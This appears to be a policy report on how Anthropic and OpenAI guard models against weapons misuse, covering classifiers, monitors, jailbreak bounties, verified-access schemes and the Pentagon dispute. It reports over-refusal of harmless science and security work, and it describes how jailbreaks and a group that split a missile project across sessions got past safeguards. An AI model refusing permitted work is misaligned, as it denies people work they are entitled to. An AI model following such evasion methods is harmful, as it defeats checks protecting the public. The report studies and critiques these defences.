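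### Anthropic's classifiers

In the 2025 design, an input classifier scored the user's message. An output classifier scored the model's reply after every token (a word or part of a word) to estimate whether the complete reply would be harmful. If a score passed a set threshold, the system stopped the reply there.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). About 183 took an active part. They were offered up to $15,000 a report to find a single jailbreak that produced detailed answers to ten forbidden CBRN questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task, with a plausible range from 3,200 to 7,400. No jailbreak in their 113 reports produced answers to all ten questions in even half the detail that an unrestricted model gives. One had appeared to, but only because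 a software fault kept sending text to the user briefly after the classifier had flagged it.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a usable product. Sharma and colleagues then built a milder version that covered only chemical weapons. In an automated test, it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. With a constitution for all CBRN weapons, the same method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

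Combining the best results from these two systems would be a mistake, because they were tested differently. Human testers spent thousands of hours on the prototype, which was not commercially viable. The version that was practical to run was tested only against automated attacks.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a successor that uses far less compute. Further testing had shown that a classifier could miss harmful replies when it scored them without the question, so Anthropic replaced the earlier pair of classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that scores the reply and the conversation together. This took about 50% more compute. The team then put a smaller classifier in front, so that the large one examined only about a tenth of the traffic.

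Replacing the small classifier with a linear probe saved the most computation. While a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a probe is a simple formula that turns these into a score for harmfulness. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. For one medium-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

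The probe has to score every token, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. If a harmful reply and a harmless one begin with the same innocent paragraph, ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 50%, although it contains nothing harmful. The team therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens and weighted each position's error in proportion to exp(z/τ), where z is the averaged score and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. The innocent paragraph has a low score, so its error hardly counts. A high score in a harmless exchange counts heavily, as it should, because a single false alarm would cut off the rest of the reply.

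In the finished system the probe scores everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part alone because the two parts tend to make different mistakes. The table gives the results for the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

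| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts by testers | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (older pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The reduction in computation is large and hard to dispute. The paper's introduction compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, which makes the fall in refusals look more impressive than it is. The older pair refused only 0.073% in the new comparison, so most of the improvement came before the new design. The finished system also refuses slightly more than the two systems that preceded it.

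The finished system is probably more robust than the older pair, but the test doesn't establish by how much. Testers found a single vulnerability in 1,736 hours, which is very little to calculate a rate from. If the finished system had been no better than the older pair, they would still have had roughly a 12% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in that many attempts. The questions and rewards also changed between rounds, which makes the rounds harder to compare.

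### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement in ChatGPT agent. A fast classifier first flags messages that concern biology. For those messages, a slower reasoning model checks the reply against the detailed classification and determines whether the user may see it. The monitoring covers all of the agent's traffic, including the user's messages, the agent's use of outside tools and the final answer.

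For the first stage, OpenAI required a recall of at least 95% and measured 96.0%, with a precision of 73.7%. About a quarter of the material it passed on as biology was therefore about something else, but this does little harm because the second stage can still clear it. The second stage had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7%, so it missed about one in six of the replies it should have caught, and about a third of those it flagged were acceptable. OpenAI had filled this test with borderline cases and jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version, so the monitor presumably does better on ordinary traffic.

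For Astra, OpenAI kept both stages and added classifiers that, like Anthropic's probe, use the model's activations. In higher-risk uses, these can pause a reply while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful, and the reply resumes if it isn't. The first stage now escalates a message if any one of several classifiers flags it. OpenAI reports that the reasoning monitor performs about as well as it did for GPT-5.5, an earlier model. Most of the recent gains therefore seem to come from the model's own refusals, which OpenAI also said it focused on in its work on Astra.

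Adding another layer helps only if it catches some of the requests that the others miss. Suppose that refusal training fails against 2% of attacks and the monitor misses 16%. If the failures are unrelated, about 0.3% of attacks get past both. If the monitor misses every attack that gets past the refusals, the figure stays at 2%. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tested ChatGPT agent, warned that the product relied so heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use that the monitoring could become a single point of failure.

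### What the threshold costs legitimate users

A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. For any given classifier, a lower threshold catches more violations but also blocks more legitimate work. Better training can reduce both kinds of error. Sharma and colleagues first set limits on wrongful refusals, such as an increase of at most half a percentage point on one set of ordinary conversations, and then picked the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. How many wrongful refusals to accept is partly a commercial judgement, and users can't tell from the usage policy what limit the developer chose.

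The average refusal rate over all traffic can also be much lower than the rate for particular groups of users. If one query in a thousand came from a professional biologist, and half of all blocked queries were theirs, a system that refused 0.05% of all traffic would refuse a quarter of the biologists' queries. The real proportions aren't public, but refusals do fall disproportionately on scientific questions. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in wrongful refusals on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did.

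OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 wrongly refused 8.3% of a set of harmless biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol 1.1% and Astra 2.2%. It calls the increase from Sol to Astra a slight regression, which is fair in absolute terms, although the rate doubled. These figures also exclude the monitor.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested the models with safeguards on and found a larger change. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. SecureBio counted an answer with no real substance as a refusal, which is sensible because such an answer is little use to a scientist. On these numbers, OpenAI halved the share of dangerous requests that got through and made harmless ones nearly five times as likely to fail. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a model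 that might help with a pandemic weapon, though the people whose harmless requests are refused are mostly doing useful research.

The effect on computer security is much greater. Security teams often write a small working attack to find out whether a flaw is serious enough to fix first. Under the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks in OpenAI's test, compared with 92% under the looser settings available to verified defenders. For simulated attacks like those companies commission against themselves, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. OpenAI has deliberately withheld this help from the general public, even though much of the demand for it is legitimate, so these refusals aren't classifier errors. Anthropic explains in its overview of its safety practices that its restrictions similarly range from ransomware, which has almost no defensive use, to the discovery of vulnerabilities,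 which is routine work for defenders.

### Why a block is not a violation

These error rates explain why Anthropic states in its policy that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". At a refusal rate of 0.05%, ten million queries produce 5,000 blocks, very few of which can come from people building weapons. If every block counted as a breach of contract, Anthropic would be accusing thousands of students, doctors and researchers, and would have to either ignore its own accusations or close many innocent users' accounts.

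Separating the safeguard from the rule lets Anthropic block requests on fairly weak suspicion and keep its sanctions for cases with better evidence, which usually requires a review of the account. A wrongful block is annoying but usually bearable, whereas a wrongful ban could cut off a laboratory's access in the middle of a project. Honest users also have less reason to avoid a whole subject for fear of sanctions.

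Conversely, a request that the policy forbids is still a violation even if the model answers it, so users cannot argue that the answer amounted to permission.

Anthropic forbids people to "intentionally bypass" its guardrails without authorisation. A virologist whose harmless question is blocked will naturally rephrase it and try again, and her second attempt may look much like the start of a jailbreak. The sensible reading is that clarifying an honest question isn't bypassing anything, but this isn't explicit in the policy, and Anthropic could easily add a sentence to make it so.

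Safeguards are also less open than written policies, because a developer can widen what it blocks without changing the policy. The limits users meet depend on thresholds and internal lists that the company can alter at any time. When OpenAI quietly dropped its ban on military use, readers could find the edit by comparing the two versions of the policy, but they have no published versions to compare when a company changes a classifier's threshold.

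### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025. Over four rounds of testing and patching, it found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI was preparing to release. OpenAI reports that it patched them all. The institute could see the monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's internal policy text, so an ordinary attacker would have had a harder time finding them.

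Other testers of the same product found less. FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks and found three weaknesses, each of which let testers get past some of the safeguards but not all of them. It judged the agent more resistant than comparable models. Sixteen testers with relevant PhDs made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI fixed these or decided on review that the content was acceptable. In another 25 submissions, testers complained that the agent had refused something harmless.

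Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's finished 2026 system, but they counted only attacks that drew answers to all eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found one serious vulnerability, which drew answers to at least six of the questions. That makes it a universal jailbreak under the usual definition, also given in one of the paper's footnotes, of a jailbreak that works on a majority of questions. In another footnote, they disclose that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks in the version with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and substantial effort.

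The time experts needed has not risen steadily. Four attacks on the older pair of classifiers answered all eight questions, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Serious but incomplete attacks took an average of 33 hours against the two classifiers in sequence, and the one against the finished system took 30. It is progress that an incomplete success now takes about as long as a complete one used to, but 30 hours is still less than a normal working week.

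The defence did best in the tests of Astra. Four private firms searched for jailbreaks, with more access than ordinary users have, including feedback on which safeguard had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to obtain forbidden help and leave the model capable enough to be useful. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing software exploits, and OpenAI says it has put mitigations in place. The company chose the firms and set the criteria, so these results are weaker evidence than an independent test with the same access would be.

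Developers also pay the public to find flaws in their safeguards. In April 2026 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer five biosafety questions, as Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) reports. The offer covered GPT-5.5 only in a desktop coding application. Anthropic runs a bounty for flaws in its classifiers through HackerOne and takes reports of jailbreaks by email. A bounty gives testers permission to do what the usage policies otherwise forbid, and lets the developer repair a flaw before someone dangerous finds it. But it reveals only the flaws that people choose to report, and someone who wants a weapon has no reason to report one.

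### Whether a higher cost is protection enough

OpenAI thinks that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort. Its case for this approach is that an attacker working on a weapon would need help repeatedly over weeks or months, and every failed attempt would give the company a chance to notice and close the account. *Risky Business*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, likewise concludes that such prolonged use makes detection and intervention feasible with proper safeguards.

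Sharma and colleagues support this with a simple calculation. Their most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a project. With ten steps, the chance of getting one every time is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They present this as an illustration, and it is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and doesn't account for an attacker retrying a failed step or finding the answer elsewhere.

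Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a test of difficult science questions, on which it normally scored 74.2%. Under two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older classifiers, its score fell to 32.3% and 49%. Guessing would score about 25%, so under the first attack the model did only slightly better than chance. This would be an especially serious problem for a novice, who couldn't tell which answers were wrong. But the difference between the two scores suggests that a more careful attacker could find a method that does less damage, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge.

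OpenAI also tested whether the answers that aren't blocked would help a beginner. People with scientific backgrounds outside biology took quizzes on producing two biological agents, with and without a pre-release version of ChatGPT agent. They averaged 50.5% with it and 44.7% without it on one quiz, and 36.9% and 37.8% on the other. The study was designed to detect only a large effect, and each quiz lasted an hour, so it shows little about what a patient person could extract over several months.

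The main weakness in the argument that jailbreaks take a lot of effort to find is that the work has to be done only once. A universal jailbreak may take 100 hours to find, but it then works until the developer discovers and repairs the flaw. The person who finds it can also pass it on, so the eventual user doesn't need the skill or time to find one. The bounties give a rough idea of what a jailbreak would cost to buy. If $25,000 is enough to interest skilled testers, a small organisation could afford that too, although someone selling to terrorists would presumably want more.

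Automation may further lower the price of finding jailbreaks. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used 200,000 hours on chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, not counting the computing for the attacking models. If such a chip rents for $2 an hour, that is $400,000. An outsider would get less for the money, because OpenAI's attackers could see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. An outsider would also risk detection throughout. But OpenAI says its attacking models are becoming more efficient, and other people's will become more efficient too.

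The protection depends a good deal on who is attacking. It is strongest against a lone novice, who probably can't find a universal jailbreak, may not know anyone who would sell one, and would struggle to recognise a bad answer. It is much weaker against a state or a well-funded group, which can hire experts for a few hundred hours and check the model's answers in its own laboratory. Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5 concerned these well-resourced attackers, who could easily afford a jailbreak.

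## Exceptions for verified researchers and governments

Groups with the resources to jailbreak a model often want the same information as vaccine researchers, biodefence laboratories and the testers whom banks hire to break into their systems. When the requests are identical, even a very good classifier can't tell attackers from legitimate users. The developer has to find out who is asking, so it blocks such requests from the general public and makes exceptions for users it has verified.

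Exceptions also let a developer keep its default safeguards strict. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company released Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier because refining it first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the newer classifier fires 85% less often on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. But research and development queries in the life sciences still go to Anthropic's Opus models. Scientists who need the stronger model have to apply for Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards.

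The demand for exceptions is easiest to see in computer security. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates from all the leading models. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos models through Project Glasswing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that these organisations found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026. The count is Anthropic's own, and the flaws still had to be repaired after they were found, but if the models had refused to help, many of them would have been left for attackers to find.

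### How verified access works

Anthropic publishes detailed rules for its security scheme in *Cyber Verification Program*. An owner or administrator applies once for the whole organisation, while independent researchers apply for themselves. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number.

Applicants then describe their work, which determines the tier they can join. Defense Access is for people who investigate attacks, analyse malicious software and check whether reported flaws are real. Red Team Access is for people who test systems by attacking them with permission. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

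Applicants for the higher tiers must provide more evidence. An in-house team that wants Red Team Access must prove that its organisation runs a security programme and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work. Anthropic asks for evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register. For security controls, including background checks on staff, it relies on the organisation's own attestation. It aims to decide on Defense Access in two days, enough time to confirm that a company exists but not to learn much about its employees.

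Approval changes which safeguards apply. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated cyber operations, five times each. Help Net Security reports that without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Defense Access, the tier Anthropic grants fastest, is therefore of limited use to somebody planning an attack.

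Monitoring continues after approval. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data, and by default people review what its automated systems flag. Organisations that already have zero data retention for its most capable models can keep it when they join. Anthropic plans to replace that arrangement with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which customers will store the data in cloud infrastructure they control and, by default, do any human review themselves. This protects a customer's secrets, but it works badly if the person misusing the model is senior enough to influence the review.

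Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. It limits Red Team Access to 75 people per organisation and Specialized Access to 25. An organisation that exceeds its limit loses that access in every workspace until it removes the extra users. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes compared

OpenAI's security scheme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the classifiers and other safeguards around the main model for approved defenders, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed a set of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and 2.0% with Blue access, so nearly all the refusals for this kind of work came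 from the model's own training. OpenAI had to train a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95.0%. A developer can exempt users from a classifier just by changing settings, but may need another model to exempt them from trained refusals.

OpenAI gives trusted access for biology research only to organisations. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a research purpose that fits the institution's mission, and approved users may do only the work described in their application. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a related scheme for select institutions that have service agreements with the company. This scheme allows more detailed answers on dual-use topics but still blocks help with weaponisation. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program similarly adjusts the safeguards for professional research and leaves all other safeguards in place.

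| Programme | Who can apply | What approval changes | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security | Organisations; individuals for the lowest tier only | Fewer blocks, depending on tier | About 200 Glasswing partners in June 2026, before the schemes merged |
| Anthropic, life sciences | Life sciences professionals, at first only in US organisations | Mythos 5.1 with safeguards set for research | "First participants" in September 2026 |
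| OpenAI, security | Individuals and organisations | Fewer blocks, or specially trained models | Thousands of people in 2,000 organisations and workspaces in September 2026 |
| OpenAI, biology | Organisations only | More detailed answers on dual-use topics | None given |

The Glasswing figure comes from SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release*, and the Daybreak figure from OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). OpenAI's scheme has grown quickly since April, when the company's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) mentioned hundreds of teams.

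The security schemes are much larger than the biology ones, for good reason. Millions of organisations run vulnerable software, and each has to repair its own copy before somebody attacks it, so a defence that reaches only a few of them fails. By contrast, a vaccine that one laboratory develops can protect everyone. The worst misuse in biology is also harder to reverse, because nobody can recall a contagious pathogen the way a company can restore its computers from a backup.

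Approved users must still follow the usage policies. Anthropic prohibits some activities in every security tier, including mass destruction of data or devices, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Its security exceptions don't extend to biology, so a tester with Specialized Access faces the same biology safeguards as an ordinary user. OpenAI forbids approved defenders from testing systems without authorisation, and it keeps the ban on weapons in its biology schemes.

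### Insiders, stolen accounts and excluded laboratories

Verification can confirm who people are and where they work, but not what they will do later. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The US Justice Department concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. If that conclusion is right, the attacker would probably have passed all of these programmes' checks on identity, employer and stated purpose.

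The more people a developer approves, the more likely it is that one of them is dangerous. If 200 organisations each filled their 75 Red Team Access seats, 15,000 people would have access. Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam told SC Media that adding partners to Glasswing meant "a larger blast radius if controls fail". Anthropic reduces this risk by limiting seats and by allowing only members of the team named in the application to use the higher tiers.

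OpenAI puts much of the responsibility on the institution. Its biology terms require periodic reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, channels for reporting misconduct and a named person to handle insider threats. The institution must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access. These requirements are sensible, but an institution can report only what it notices, and it risks losing access when it does report. OpenAI's own monitoring has to catch misuse when the institution is slow to report it or complicit.

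Someone who steals a verified account gets the looser safeguards without passing any of the checks, so both companies concentrate on how users log in. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September 2026. Anthropic requires login methods that resist phishing for its two higher tiers and will extend this requirement to Defense Access on 15 December 2026. Until then, Defense Access users can connect software with digital keys that expire after seven days, and an automated agent could do a great deal with a stolen key in that time. In 2025 Anthropic also reported paying outside firms to watch black markets and public forums for leaked credentials.

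Access can also spread through products that approved companies build. Anthropic lets approved security firms use the model on a customer's behalf, with separate permission, as long as the customer never prompts the model or sees its raw output. In June 2026 OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* barred approved organisations from extending their access to outside customers. By September more than 35 partner products and services were bringing OpenAI's Daybreak models to businesses. These products and services get defences to people who would never apply for access, but OpenAI then depends on each partner to keep attackers out.

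The same checks exclude legitimate users. An independent researcher, however skilled, can't get Red Team Access, and a new testing firm has to wait a year. In biology, a small university laboratory may have neither a service agreement with OpenAI nor a named head of insider threats. Foreign laboratories face another obstacle, because Mythos 5.1 was initially available only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad.

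Some applicants are excluded for reasons they can't change. According to an October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers the legal environment where an organisation operates, the risk that somebody will divert the capability and the risk that a government will compel access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. These risks are real, and a laboratory can't remove them by improving its own security. But outbreaks often start far from the United States, and the laboratories closest to them may have the least access. Those laboratories could still use the ordinary models, but they would lose the strongest help.

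A narrow exceptions programme still seems right for biology work that could enable a catastrophe, because wrongly approving one attacker could cause a disaster, whereas wrongly rejecting a laboratory delays its work. The case for caution would be stronger if developers also published how many applications they reject, from which countries and on what grounds, so that outsiders could see how much the caution hinders legitimate research.

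### Testing safeguards without permission

Verified access doesn't help researchers who study the safeguards themselves. Anthropic's ban on unauthorised jailbreaking and OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing" still apply to approved users, so a researcher who wants to test whether a model will help with a weapon has to get the company's permission or break its rules.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers make two commitments to protect researchers who test their models in good faith and follow accepted disclosure rules. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue these researchers. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts for the testing. To avoid protecting only friendly researchers, companies would let independent institutions such as universities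 help decide who qualifies, or give suspended researchers a fair appeal.

A promise not to close researchers' accounts matters as much as a promise not to sue them. A company is unlikely to sue a university, but closing an account is quick and easy, and it ends the research. Fear of losing access may also discourage researchers from publishing unwelcome results. Longpre and colleagues argued that researchers selected by the company are no substitute for independent ones.

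An attacker could claim to be a researcher to gain the protection of a safe harbour. This risk is more serious for weapons than for most software flaws, because a successful jailbreak may itself produce the dangerous information. To limit it, a safe harbour could depend on conduct instead of claimed motives, requiring researchers to register beforehand, stop once they have shown that a safeguard fails, report the failure promptly and keep hazardous output private. It would not protect someone who collected detailed weapons instructions for weeks.

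Neither company's usage policy contains a general safe harbour of this kind. The exemption for security research in Anthropic's policy applies to the section on hacking, not to the ban on bypassing Claude's guardrails. Both companies instead offer authorised routes, mainly bounties for reporting flaws. In Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, experienced testers could apply for an invitation to look for universal jailbreaks on CBRN subjects. These routes work reasonably well for finding flaws that the company wants to know about. They are less useful to someone who suspects that the company's account of its safeguards is wrong, because that person needs the company's permission to check.

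### Governments as customers

A policy that bans weapons is awkward to apply to governments, because they can have lawful reasons to build weapons and can change the law. Anthropic's policy lets the company tailor restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges that the limits in the contract and the applicable safeguards are adequate to mitigate the harm.

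That gives Anthropic wide discretion. The paragraph lists no prohibition that every contract must keep, not even the one on biological weapons, and it doesn't require the company to publish what it has agreed. It applies only to governmental customers, so a private company that designs missiles for the government is still bound by the ordinary ban on weapons work, even if the government has an exception.

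Anthropic also made Claude Gov, a version of its model for government that "refuses less" when handling sensitive or classified material, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* (2025). A government exception can therefore change the model's behaviour as well as the contract.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July. By September the department was insisting that it be allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic later told a court that it had agreed to drop every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic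 seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

The Pentagon held that it must be free to use technology it has bought for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors shouldn't dictate how. A democratic argument for this is that voters can remove a government but not a software company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military makes operational decisions. He said the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and that current AI systems were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports.

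Talks collapsed in late February 2026. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label previously associated with foreign adversaries. The designation barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Days earlier, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply its technology. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in California, pointed out that the proposal treated the company as essential to national security just before the government declared it a threat.

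The government had relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic had to litigate in two courts. In California it won a temporary order in March and a judgment on four of its five claims on 27 August, Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains. Lin ruled that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond. She also rejected the government's argument that Anthropic might keep secret access to models after the military installed them. She found that it had no such access and called its technology "no riskier" than other opaque AI models, MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

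In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the statute depends on what a company does, not why. It found that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The court found it sufficient that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court also cited past refusals, which Anthropic had since resolved.

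This reasoning matters beyond Anthropic because it treats the safeguard itself as a source of risk. Every developer trains its models and can update them, and most train them to refuse something. Seventeen former national security officials made a similar point in a brief asking the full court to reconsider, warning that no company can keep a promise of safe development if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" leads to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant one, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since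 2018.

The Pentagon continued to use Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran after the talks collapsed, as The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* noted in March. By September, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work as Anthropic's talks failed. OpenAI says the contract allows all lawful purposes but still rules out domestic mass surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons. For these limits, it relies on existing law, on running the models in the cloud and on keeping control of its safeguards. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would hold even where the law allowed the use. OpenAI's approach avoided a confrontation, but its limits depend more on how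 the government reads the law. And if control over a model's design is enough to make a supplier a risk, OpenAI's technical safeguards could attract the same complaint. Outsiders can't easily compare the full contracts. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

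### What a private policy can do against a state

Anthropic kept its two limits, which shows that a company can restrict a government's use of its models by refusing to sell. Anthropic lost military business but was not ruined. Its shares began trading in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A smaller developer that depended on defence contracts might have given in. The refusal also applied only to Anthropic's own models. The Pentagon could turn to other companies, and one supplier's limits have little effect if its competitors will accept the work.

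The Pentagon now objects to more than the two limits. The day after the shares began trading, its technology chief, Emil Michael, complained that Anthropic's terms prohibit weapons development and battlefield management. The public policy does contain both bans, the second in a list of forbidden kinds of surveillance. Anthropic says it had offered the department itself far looser terms, but Michael was also talking about the department's contractors, and the paragraph on government customers doesn't mention them.

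Neither of the two limits concerned biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic gave up every other contractual restriction, as it told the court it had agreed to do, the main external limit on using its models for those weapons would be the phrase "all lawful uses". That is a substantial limit for biological and chemical weapons, because US law and treaties already forbid developing them. It would not prevent work on nuclear weapons, which the United States lawfully maintains. It also would not restrain a government that ran a secret programme and declared it legal, unless the model itself refused. Such refusals were part of the court's case against Anthropic.

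## Finding violations by monitoring accounts

Trained refusals and classifiers mostly judge one request or one conversation at a time, so a patient user can get round them by dividing up the work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used the company's model, Claude, to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions, so that no single session revealed the purpose. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic closed the accounts after an internal investigation, but by then the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

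Account monitoring can catch such users because it compares messages, sessions and accounts. In another case from the same report, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find intermediaries who would ship European goods to Russia, apparently for defence customers. Each request for a price or a supplier looked ordinary, and only the combination of requests revealed the scheme.

Monitoring can also take longer than a real-time block, because no user is waiting for the result, so a developer can use slower models and human judgement. But the user already has the answers by the time anyone reviews them. A weapons project takes months or years, so a review within a few days could still interrupt it.

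### From a flag to a new rule

OpenAI describes its process in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is mainly about shootings and other violence. Automated systems flag suspicious activity using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files. Trained staff then review the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They either find that the user broke the policy, mark the case for a closer look, or dismiss it. A small number of cases get an in-depth investigation that uses structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI doesn't give the number of flags, the share that staff dismiss or the size of the review team, so outsiders can't tell how thorough the reviews are.

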